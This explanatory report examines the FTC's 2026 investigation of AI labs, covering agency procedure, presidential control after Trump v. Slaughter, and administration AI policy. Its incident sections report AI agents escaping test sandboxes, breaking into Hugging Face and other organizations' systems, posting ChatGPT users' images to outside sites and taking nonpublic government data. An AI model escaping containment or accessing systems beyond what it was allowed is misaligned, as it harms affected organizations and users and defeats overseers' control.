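# How far the FTC's 2026 investigation of AI labs can go under the Trump administration

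## The investigation so far

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US federal consumer protection and competition law. In the summer of 2026, it began investigating whether products from OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and other AI developers are harming consumers. The agency confirmed the investigation on September 30, sent OpenAI and Anthropic long demands for documents on October 14, and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. As of that date, it had not publicly accused any company of breaking the law.

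The investigation fits awkwardly with the rest of federal policy because the Trump administration has mostly taken a hands-off approach to AI. President Trump appointed the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and how far the agency will push two of the country's most prominent AI companies depends on both law and politics.

### The agency and its procedure

Congress created the FTC in 1914 and gave it five seats. The president nominates the commissioners, the Senate confirms them for seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The president also picks the chairman, who directs the staff and largely decides what they work on. Trump made Ferguson chairman in January 2025. Formal steps, such as filing a lawsuit, require a majority vote of the sitting commissioners.

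The relevant law is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Neither definition is specific to AI, and Section 5 does not make it illegal simply to build a dangerous model. The FTC therefore has to address AI safety indirectly, through what the labs told their customers and any harm to those customers.

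Before any case goes to a judge, FTC lawyers investigate by gathering documents and questioning people. They may then drop the matter, negotiate a settlement or ask the commissioners to sue. Until the commissioners vote to bring a case, the company is not a defendant and the agency has proved nothing. The main tool at this stage is the civil investigative demand (CID), a civil subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony. News reports mostly call it a subpoena.

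The 2026 investigation is a law enforcement matter, separate from the study of AI chatbots that the FTC began in September 2025. For that study, the agency ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta Platforms, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b), which lets it make companies answer questions, usually for a public report, so that it can study an industry broadly without pursuing a specific law enforcement action. OpenAI is the only company that officials have named in both the study and the 2026 investigation.

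### The break-ins

Most coverage of the investigation ties it to a series of incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, accessed systems without authorization. In the best-known incident, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, models the company was testing escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

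OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own test transcripts, where it found similar incidents. According to *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic had been running evaluations with an outside partner and had told Claude that the setting was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. Three Claude models used the connection to enter the real systems of three organizations. The intrusions dated back to April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July. It reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. By early September, Anthropic had disclosed four such break-ins, according to its own assessment of the incidents.

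These cases are slightly odd for a consumer protection agency because the victims were organizations, not people using a chatbot. Another OpenAI disclosure fits the FTC's remit much better because it involves ordinary customers' photos. Deutscher (2026), in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*, reports that in late September OpenAI revealed that rogue agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites on at least 53 occasions. The agents had taken the images from a training dataset that OpenAI builds partly from what people type and upload to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, though users can opt out.

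More incidents came to light through September. Agents tied to OpenAI downloaded nonpublic data from Australia's healthcare statistics agency, in what Deutscher described as the first disclosed case involving a government body. Axios reported on September 26 that the two labs and outside security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents, some of them unknown to the public. Two days later OpenAI announced that it would halt the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did poorly in safety testing.

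### When the investigation began, and why

Officials say the FTC did not open its investigation because of the break-ins. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation began before the OpenAI model went rogue. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that it began before OpenAI's disclosure of July 21.

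The evidence that the investigation began before July 21 is thinner than its repetition suggests. *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, reports a more modest claim from a senior FTC official, that Ferguson "had concerns about the companies" before the Hugging Face attack and that the attack made the issue more urgent. He could have had concerns without opening an investigation. Walker describes the investigation as weeks old on September 30, which would be an odd description if it had been running for at least ten weeks. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) places the opening in "this summer", which is compatible with either account. None of these reports gives an exact date. An agency also has an obvious interest in saying it was already investigating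 a problem before it made the news.

If the officials are right, though, rogue agents were probably not the original subject of the investigation. Reuters dates the first reports of such incidents to July, and Anthropic did not know about its own cases until the end of that month. An investigation that began in June or early July would more likely have started from ordinary consumer protection questions, such as what the labs promised in their advertising or what they did with people's data. The FTC has not confirmed this inference. But the document demands that followed in October cover marketing and privacy as well as the security incidents, which is roughly what one would expect if the agency had added the break-ins to a broader inquiry.

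If the FTC had opened the investigation purely in response to the Hugging Face incident, the whole effort might depend on whether an attack on another company's servers counts as an injury to consumers. A broader investigation gives the agency other grounds for a case. It could also end in a narrow, conventional outcome, such as one about privacy wording, that has little to do with the safety of the models.

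Deutscher suggests that the investigation may also cover health data, because in July OpenAI launched features that let ChatGPT answer questions about users' medical records. She also points to plans to examine chatbots' effects on children as if they were new in September 2026, but they are part of a study the FTC launched a year earlier.

### September 30

The New York Post first reported on September 30 that Ferguson was preparing civil investigative demands that would require AI executives to hand over documents and testify about the safety of their models. Before noon, the FTC confirmed the investigation to CBS News and a senior official confirmed it to Reuters. An agency spokesperson confirmed it to Axios later that day.

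The speed of the FTC's confirmation is notable because the agency ordinarily keeps its investigations confidential and declines to say whether one exists. Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026), which relays the Washington Post's reporting, describes a senior official who would speak only anonymously because the investigation was not public. The agency's spokesperson confirmed it to other outlets the same day, so the FTC was apparently happy for people to know. The timing made the news more striking, because AI executives had signed the voluntary commitments of the White House Accord with Trump at the White House only the day before.

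Officials were much vaguer about what they were investigating. A source told ABC News that the FTC had opened "a broad probe into the safety of AI systems" (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Reuters described the subject as the technology's potential dangers to consumers. According to Deutscher, a New York Times source said the FTC would review whether the companies had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices and would "probably" look at whether rogue agents had harmed consumers. *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), Bot Mutiny's digest of the CBS and ABC reports, notes that neither outlet described any specific conduct under examination.

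These descriptions mean different things. The FTC has no power to license AI models, though an inquiry into "the safety of AI systems" sounds like the work of a technical regulator that tests models and decides whether they are fit for release. Whatever FTC officials call the investigation, a case under Section 5 would have to rest on deception or unfairness, and by October the language had narrowed accordingly.

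### The October demands

On October 14, the FTC sent civil investigative demands (CIDs) to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as its source for the demands, and that person said the focus was on potential consumer protection violations. Each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for marketing materials and for documents about security incidents, how the companies safeguard their models, and their privacy policies.

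The combination makes sense for a deception case. Marketing materials show what a company told the public, while incident records and internal safety documents show what its staff knew. Investigators can compare the two to see whether the company advertised a product as safe, or as careful with personal data, when its own files showed otherwise. Brinsa similarly argues that safety statements the labs published voluntarily could become evidence under ordinary consumer protection law. These include system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks when they release it. Labs that have said more about their precautions have given investigators more to compare with their records.

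Safeguarding practices also bear on unfairness. A company can injure people without having promised them anything, and whether it acted unfairly then depends on what precautions it took and whether its customers could have protected themselves. A person who uploads a photo to ChatGPT, for example, cannot inspect the sandbox where OpenAI tests its agents.

*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and declined to comment further. Their existence is therefore certain, but the details of their length and contents come from Curi's one unnamed source. The four reported categories are plausible, but such a short summary leaves out most of what a 50-page demand can contain, including how far back the requests go and which products they cover.

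The same source told Curi that the agency would also seek testimony from top executives and send demands to outside AI organizations. The demands for testimony came first. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify on Monday, October 26. This time the information came from an FTC spokesperson, who said that people at other AI companies had also received such demands but would not name those people or their companies. The demands went out the day Anthropic began pitching its share offering to investors.

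Twelve days is a short gap between asking for documents and asking for witnesses, since lawyers usually like to read the files before they question the people who wrote them. But a demand for testimony can set a date well in the future, and Curi's report gives no dates for the testimony. The quick sequence could mean that investigators already have a good idea of what they want to ask, or equally that the agency wanted to be seen to be acting.

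As of early December 2026, the October 26 demands appear to be the latest publicly known step in the investigation. Silence of that length is normal at this stage, because companies take weeks or months to assemble documents on this scale and the FTC has no duty to announce what it receives.

### Who is covered

Officials have confirmed two companies by name, OpenAI and Anthropic. The official cited by Reuters called the investigation industry-wide, and the FTC has repeatedly referred to other AI companies without naming them. The seven companies named in the 2025 chatbot study were part of a different proceeding, so that list doesn't establish which companies are under investigation in this one.

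The spokesperson's remark of October 26 is the best clue to how many companies the investigation now involves. As far as Curi could establish, only OpenAI and Anthropic had received document subpoenas by then. The spokesperson said people at other "companies" were now getting demands to testify, so either the plural was loose and referred only to OpenAI, or the FTC had already approached at least one more company.

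Accounts differ on why METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is involved. Capelouto and Gold name it in their headline alongside the two labs and write that the FTC is investigating the labs and "a prominent safety watchdog" over the dangers of their technology. Reuters lists METR among the organizations from which the FTC plans to demand information and testimony. Bot Mutiny, summarizing CBS, describes it only as one recipient of a request.

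METR looks much more like a source of information than a target. It sells no chatbot to the public, and the FTC's authority under Section 5 is mostly limited to for-profit organizations. But the agency can send a CID to anyone it believes has relevant material, whether or not it suspects them of anything. Deutscher reports that METR helped OpenAI investigate the attack on Hugging Face and that Anthropic later hired it to review the incidents involving Claude. It therefore certainly has knowledge, and probably has records, that the FTC would want and that did not pass through the labs' own lawyers. Curi's source also mentioned "third party" organizations when describing the next round of demands, a phrase that fits METR well.

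METR could still face uncomfortable questions as a witness. If a lab has cited METR's work to reassure customers, investigators may ask what METR was allowed to see, who paid for the review and whether the lab had any say over what was published. METR would have to answer these questions even though their purpose is to test the lab's claims.

### What the companies have said

OpenAI and Anthropic have said very little about the investigation. Neither responded to Axios on September 30, and CBS and Reuters got no immediate reply. After the October subpoenas, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that safety remained a top priority and said, "We will engage constructively with the FTC." *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reproduces the statement. Such wording is standard and does not rule out months of negotiation over which documents a company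 has to produce.

Stanciuc found no statement from Anthropic in the coverage up to October 17, but Curi reports that the company warned investors in the filing for its share offering that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies selling shares have strong legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong, so the warning is not a forecast. Still, changes to model design would be more serious than a fine or new wording in a privacy policy, and Anthropic's lawyers evidently thought the possibility real enough to include.

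On October 8, Semafor reported that the FTC was moving forward with its investigation but still faced questions about "how deep its investigation will get, given the Trump administration's light touch" (Gold 2026, *FTC advancing on its AI safety probe*). The agency had already confirmed the investigation, and it sent the first subpoenas six days after the article appeared.

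## How the White House controls the FTC

For most of the FTC's history, presidents had few ways to stop an investigation they disliked, because the law did not let them fire commissioners over policy. The Supreme Court ended that protection on June 29, 2026, the same summer that the FTC began investigating the AI labs. President Trump can now fire any commissioner. He has also signed an executive order that gives his staff a say in the agency's spending and legal arguments, and in October he put the FTC's chairman on a White House task force on AI. He could use any of these to push the investigation forward or hold it back.

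### The power to fire commissioners

The old rule limiting a president's power to fire FTC commissioners came from *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, in 1933 because he wanted his own people running the agency. The FTC Act let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt had alleged none of these. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for Humphrey's unpaid salary. The Supreme Court sided with the executor, reasoning that the FTC acted more like a legislature or a court than an arm of the president. The Court upheld the rule in 1958, according to Ballotpedia, but narrowed it in 2020 and 2021 when it struck down similar protections for the heads of two financial regulators.

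Trump tested what was left of the rule in March 2025 by firing both Democrats on the Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies* quotes their termination letters, which called their service "inconsistent with my administration's priorities". The statute did not allow removal for that reason. Both sued, though Bedoya later dropped out to look for other work. *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, a case summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, recounts that a district judge ordered the government to reinstate Slaughter. The appeals court refused to suspend that order, but the Supreme Court suspended it and took the case.

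The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution vests executive power in the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who exercise it for him. HR Law Watch's *Supreme Court affirms presidential power to fire executive agency officials at will* (2026) quotes the central line, "the President may remove his subordinates at will." Roberts accepted that some offices might carry no executive power, and his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The FTC was always unlikely to qualify for this exception because it issues subpoenas and sues companies.

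Even before the ruling, a president could demote an FTC chairman by giving the chairmanship to another commissioner. But the demoted chairman kept his seat and his vote, and could continue to argue for a case in public. Now Trump can remove Ferguson from the commission entirely. Ferguson has not objected, and when Trump fired the two Democrats, he said he had no doubts about the president's authority to do it.

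Firing Ferguson would not end the investigation. The subpoenas would remain in force and the staff would keep their files, so a successor would have to either continue the investigation or close it under press scrutiny. Threatening to fire a chairman is probably more useful to a president than firing him, because a chairman who knows he could lose his job over a case may not need any instructions about it. The threat would work just as well if Trump wanted the labs punished and the chairman was delaying.

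The absence of Democratic commissioners may matter more. Minority commissioners could rarely stop the majority, but they saw the staff's recommendations and could publish a dissent when the majority accepted a settlement that was too lenient. Without them, the public may never learn if FTC lawyers wanted to sue an AI lab and their superiors refused.

### The order on independent agencies

Trump started bringing the FTC under White House supervision a month before he fired its Democratic commissioners. On February 18, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, which covers the FTC and most other agencies Congress designed to be independent.

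The order's best-known provision requires these agencies to send significant regulations to the White House for review before issuing them. This requirement has little effect on the AI investigation, because a subpoena or a lawsuit against one company is not a regulation. It would matter if the FTC tried to write general rules for AI developers.

The provision on legal interpretation matters more. Under the order, the president's and the attorney general's readings of the law bind all executive branch employees, including when they argue in court. For example, if the attorney general decided that Section 5 does not cover accidents during model testing, FTC lawyers would need permission to claim that OpenAI treated its customers unfairly when its agents posted the customers' images to outside websites. The White House can block a legal theory more easily than it can make a weak one succeed,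 because judges would be free to reject a very broad reading of Section 5 even if the attorney general adopted it.

The order also requires agency chairmen to coordinate their priorities with White House policy staff. It allows the White House budget office to bar an agency from spending money on particular activities, if the restriction is consistent with law. In principle, the budget office could use this power to cut off funding for a single investigation. That would be a clumsy method, since the president can talk to the chairman directly, and federal law requires the budget office to post its spending instructions online.

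When Trump signed the order, critics objected that he had no right to direct agencies that Congress had made independent. *Slaughter* made that objection much weaker, because a president who can fire commissioners for ignoring him has little need for a separate right to instruct them.

The Justice Department, which has never had the FTC's independence, offers an example of how political control can affect an open case. In June 2025, the department settled its lawsuit to block Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks, a rival maker of networking equipment. A month later it fired two senior antitrust officials who had reportedly opposed the settlement. One of them, Roger Alford, publicly blamed the settlement on lobbyists with political connections, while the department defended it on its merits. An AI lab could similarly try to argue its case at the White House instead of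 with FTC lawyers.

### Who votes on what

The Commission entered 2026 with two Republican members, Ferguson and Mark Meador, and three of its five seats empty. A third Republican, Melissa Holyoak, had left in November 2025 to become the top federal prosecutor in Utah.

Two commissioners are enough to run the FTC. Under its rules, a majority of the members in office makes a quorum, and a majority of those taking part decides the matter. The agency operated with two members for more than a year in 2017 and 2018. When only two members vote, both have to agree, so on a two-member Commission Meador could block a lawsuit that Ferguson wanted. If one recused himself, the other could act alone.

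Many steps in an investigation do not require a vote:

| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Starting an investigation and assigning staff | Staff, under the chairman's direction |
| Authorizing the use of CIDs on a subject | The Commission, by vote |
| Issuing a particular CID under that authorization | Any one commissioner |
| Ruling on a company's petition to cancel or narrow a CID | The Commission, by vote |
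| Suing a company or accepting a consent order | The Commission, by vote |
| Closing an investigation | Senior staff can do it without a vote |

Ferguson may not have needed anyone's agreement to send the October demands. In November 2023, the Democratic-controlled Commission under Lina Khan passed a ten-year resolution authorizing civil investigative demands in investigations of AI products and services. If the October demands rest on that resolution, Ferguson's signature was enough.

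The rules make it easier to drop an investigation than to carry it through to a lawsuit. A majority of commissioners must vote for a lawsuit, and the FTC normally publishes the vote. But senior staff, whom the chairman supervises, can close an investigation themselves or stop working on it. If the White House wanted the investigation dropped, the FTC could end it without a recorded vote by the commissioners.

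The attorney general, another Trump appointee, also has a say in some cases. When the FTC wants a court to impose civil penalties, which are fines paid to the government, it generally has to offer the case to the Justice Department first and give it 45 days to decide whether to take it. This requirement would not stop the FTC from seeking an order to change a company's conduct.

### Money and staff

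The White House also proposes the FTC's budget, although Congress sets the final amount. The agency received $425.7 million in each of fiscal years 2024 and 2025. For 2026, the administration asked for $383.6 million, about 10% less. Ferguson told a House committee in May 2025 that the FTC had begun that fiscal year with about 1,315 employees and planned to shrink to about 1,100.

Those employees police mergers, monopolies and consumer fraud across nearly the whole economy, so only a small fraction of them could work on AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford as many outside lawyers as they want, and they can answer a 50-page demand with an enormous number of documents, all of which FTC staff must sort through.

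But money is probably a weaker constraint than you would expect from these numbers, because the chairman can move people onto the cases he cares about. The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over how it enrolled customers in Prime and made it hard to cancel. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025, a few days into the trial and well after the staff cuts had begun. So a smaller FTC can still see a big consumer protection case through against one of the richest companies in the world.

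An AI case would require more technical expertise than the case against Amazon, where much of the evidence consisted of web pages that any customer could look at. To show that a lab was careless with its agents, the FTC would need people who understand how labs train, test and contain them, and the labs pay such people far more than a federal agency can. After the cuts, the FTC can probably handle one serious case against one lab, but it would struggle with several at once. The cuts alone may force it to narrow an investigation that officials describe as industry-wide.

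### Ferguson's seat on the Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, four days after the FTC confirmed its investigation, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and made Ferguson one of its senior members. Trump called it the Super Intelligence Force because his administration now calls AI "super intelligence."

Accounts differ on Ferguson's rank in Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that he heads it with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, also lists as leaders Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names Clayton as the leader and lists Ferguson among the other members.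 Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, gives the most specific account, calling Ferguson, Kupor and Michael vice chairs.

Trump announced the Force on Truth Social, his social media platform, and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments* reports that his post named Clayton as head. Riley's version fits this best, and it would also explain why some reporters described a group of four leaders and others described one. Ferguson is therefore almost certainly Clayton's deputy on the Force and not his equal.

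Fortune, Riley and Stan all write that the Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Stan, it has no budget or statutory authority, so it cannot give the FTC orders. Its influence over Ferguson comes from the people he reports to there, Trump and Wiles, and Trump can fire him.

One can read the appointment as support for the investigation. By October 4, Ferguson's plans for the AI labs were national news, and a president who wanted him to stop would have had little reason to give him a bigger role in AI policy. The Force's first task also suits the FTC. According to Riley, the Force must report within 120 days on the technology's risks and opportunities, including how the government handles disclosures of security breaches, and then recommend how agencies can respond better with their existing powers. Ferguson could cite his investigation as an example. The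 seat presumably also brings him into regular contact with Wiles, which would help if a lab's lobbyists complained about him to the White House.

The less flattering reading is that Trump has made the investigator part of the team that looks after the industry. Stan points out that Ferguson is investigating two of the companies the Force is supposed to coordinate with, and that he was in the room when they signed the White House Accord. Under its charter, the Force is supposed to plan for threats from AI while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition". Other members with a large stake in how the industry does include the treasury and defense secretaries. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until March, is an outside adviser.

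Clayton's views suggest where the two roles might conflict. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown to give developers more time to evaluate new models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Clayton rejected the idea, Riley reports, and told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." He would have little reason to object to a settlement about privacy policies or advertising, but he would have reason to object to an FTC order that delayed the release of new models, because it would impose on individual companies the kind of slowdown he has rejected for the industry.

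So far the evidence favors the first reading. The FTC sent all of its October demands after Trump announced the Force, so the appointment did not stop the investigation. But subpoenas commit the agency to very little. Trump and Wiles could let Ferguson collect documents and still object to a lawsuit, and his seat gives them a chance to tell him that well before any vote.

The FTC Act restricts who outside the agency may see material a company hands over in response to a CID, so Ferguson cannot simply pass Anthropic's internal files to Clayton or other colleagues on the Force. He can still tell them in general terms where the investigation is heading. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the Force's report is due around February 1, 2027, and FTC staff may well still be reading what the labs have sent them.

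## What the administration's AI policy asks of the FTC

President Trump can steer the FTC, and since July 2025 his administration has published several documents on AI that give "light touch" a fairly specific meaning for the agency. In these documents, the administration asks the FTC to reconsider old cases that burden AI developers and to argue that federal law overrides some state AI laws, but it does not tell the agency to leave the developers alone.

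### The AI Action Plan

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan treats AI as a race for global dominance, and its opening pages are about removing rules that might slow American companies. The passage on the FTC, reproduced by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), calls on the agency to review every investigation that began under the previous administration, to make sure none relies on "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also calls on the FTC to review its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, where appropriate, try to change or cancel any that have the same effect.

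The review covered more than a dozen orders and injunctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025). Maneesha Mithal, a former FTC privacy official, told the outlet that the review was another "signal of AI deregulation at the federal level". JD Supra's *The AI Enforcement Seesaw* reports that the review has led the FTC to cancel at least one order, against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool.

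The passage's wording does not cover the 2026 investigation, which began under Trump and Ferguson. It would cover an investigation of OpenAI that the FTC opened in 2023 under Lina Khan. The plan also has no legal force of its own. It lists the passage among its recommended actions, although Holland & Knight calls the passage a directive.

The indirect effect is probably larger. FTC lawyers who have spent months checking whether old cases burden innovation can expect their superiors to ask the same about new ones. Still, the word "unduly" leaves the agency a lot of discretion. Few people would call it an undue burden for a company to have to stop making false claims. An order requiring a lab to get government approval before each release would be much harder to reconcile with the plan.

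### The December 2025 order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which aims to replace differing state AI laws with one set of national rules. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* reports that the order gave the FTC 90 days to issue a formal policy statement on how Section 5 applies to AI. Ferguson was to consult David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser. The statement had to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in IAPP's *Can the FTC preempt state AI laws?*).

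Suppose a state required companies to adjust a hiring model so that it stopped favoring one group of applicants. In the administration's view, the original answers may have been accurate, and employers bought the model expecting accuracy. By this reasoning, a company that changes the answers without telling employers is deceiving them, which Section 5 forbids, so the state is forcing companies to break federal law.

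The main target was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which required companies to take measures against discrimination by algorithms. Tech Policy Press points out that the act never expressly told companies to build ideological bias into their models, although the order alleged that it did. A few weeks before the act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, Colorado replaced it with a narrower law. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the FTC went after the new law too.

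### What the FTC's policy statement says

The FTC missed the order's 90-day deadline, March 11, 2026, by almost four months. On July 1 it released a proposed statement, which the commissioners had approved 2–0, and took public comments until July 31. As of early December it does not appear to have issued a final version, so it has only partly done what the order required.

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's answers away from what they reasonably expect, even if it does so to comply with a state law. A company can avoid this by clearly disclosing that the model puts other aims ahead of the ones its users asked for.

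When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) said it was concerned about companies that distort their models for undisclosed ideological purposes. Ferguson said the comments would help produce a policy that "advances President Donald Trump's goal of expanding America's global dominance in artificial intelligence". That is an unusual aim for a consumer protection policy, and it suggests he sees little conflict between policing AI companies and promoting them.

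The part about overriding state law looks weak. Federal law can override state law when Congress has said so, when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room, or when the two conflict, for instance because nobody could obey both. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, argues that Section 5 gives the FTC only the last of these routes, and the FTC's proposal does rest on a conflict. But according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the proposal also lets a company comply with both Colorado's law and the FTC Act, as long as it tells users prominently and persistently what it is doing. The FTC could still argue that Colorado's law gets in the way of federal aims, but that argument is harder to win.

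Some critics who usually dislike heavy regulation were also unimpressed. The International Center for Law & Economics told the FTC that its discussion of state law was so brief that it might mislead companies and courts. The think tank TechFreedom, where Jung works, had questioned the whole exercise before the proposal appeared. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) notes that the FTC's earlier policy statements on deception and unfairness summed up decided cases. None of the agency's AI cases appears to have led to a decision on the merits, so the FTC could at most offer guidance on how it thinks old principles apply.

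The passages on deception itself matter more for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), wrong answers caused by real technical limits would not violate Section 5 on their own, and companies could block illegal content or stop their models from helping with cyberattacks. But a company that overstates how rarely its system makes mistakes could still be deceiving people.

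A lab under investigation could use the first of these points in its defense. OpenAI did not design its agents to break into Hugging Face, so its lawyers could compare the escape to a hallucination, an unintended failure of imperfect technology. The comparison would help less if OpenAI had told customers that its containment worked better than it did, since overstating safety can presumably be deceptive if overstating accuracy can.

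The proposal also leaves out Section 5's ban on unfair practices, the ground for a case about careless testing. In its Federal Register abstract, the FTC describes the subject as the ban on deceptive practices by companies that market AI systems. A final statement could address unfairness, but for now the administration's main text on Section 5 and AI gives little sign of how far Ferguson may take an unfairness claim.

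### The White House Accord

Unlike the Action Plan and the 2025 order, which dealt with regulators, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals with the companies' own conduct. Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Later government statements name SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, in its place. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

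The one-page Accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Judging by the commitments the White House published in December, these are technical controls on the models, an internal safety team, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the company's board.

The Accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and Trump himself called it "morally binding", so no court or agency can enforce the Accord itself. A company that ignored it would mainly risk bad publicity and the president's anger. His anger may matter to companies that sell to the government or, like Nvidia, need its permission to export their best chips. The FTC could act if a company falsely told customers that it was keeping its promises, since that might be deception.

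Basu mentions no promise from the government in return, such as holding off on enforcement. The text even refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

The people at the signing drew different conclusions from it. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start". Vice President JD Vance said later that day that companies "have to build products that are safe and good for American consumers". Raw Story reports that he suggested the Justice Department and the FTC still had an enforcement role if companies did not do so. The FTC confirmed its investigation the next day, so Vance may well have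 known about it when he spoke.

### The December deadlines

The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the six companies met members of the Super Intelligence Force and agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out the commitments from the White House's statement:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
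| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These deadlines are easy to meet. A company can hire an auditor on December 31 even if the auditor hasn't started work, and Stan notes that the audits have no completion deadline. The January standards are the companies' own internal ones. The companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting date.

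The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That fairly describes the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the summer.

Ferguson attended the meeting, which could help the companies he is investigating. They can tell the FTC that a lawsuit would add nothing because they are already fixing the problem under White House supervision, on a schedule its chairman helped set. Officials who want to avoid a court fight could find this persuasive.

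The same commitments will also give the FTC evidence. By February each lab should have a written minimum standard for controlling its models. FTC lawyers could ask for that standard, compare it with what the lab does, and demand an auditor's findings. The standards would help less with the incidents of 2026, which happened before the standards existed. But a lab that adopts an obvious precaution in January may have to explain why it lacked that precaution the previous July.

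### The October demand to report incidents

The White House had sounded much tougher in October. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government systems without authorization, the Force published a statement that went well beyond the Accord. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the statement in full. It requires AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, repair the harm and put safeguards in place to prevent a recurrence. It describes this process as "not optional" and as a national security obligation.

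The demand applies to all AI companies, including those that never signed the Accord. But the statement cites no law that requires this, and Curi and colleagues note that it does not explain what would happen to a company that did not comply. The Force has no power to impose penalties itself, so to punish a lab that kept an incident quiet, the government would have to find an existing law that the lab had broken, such as a computer crime statute or Section 5.

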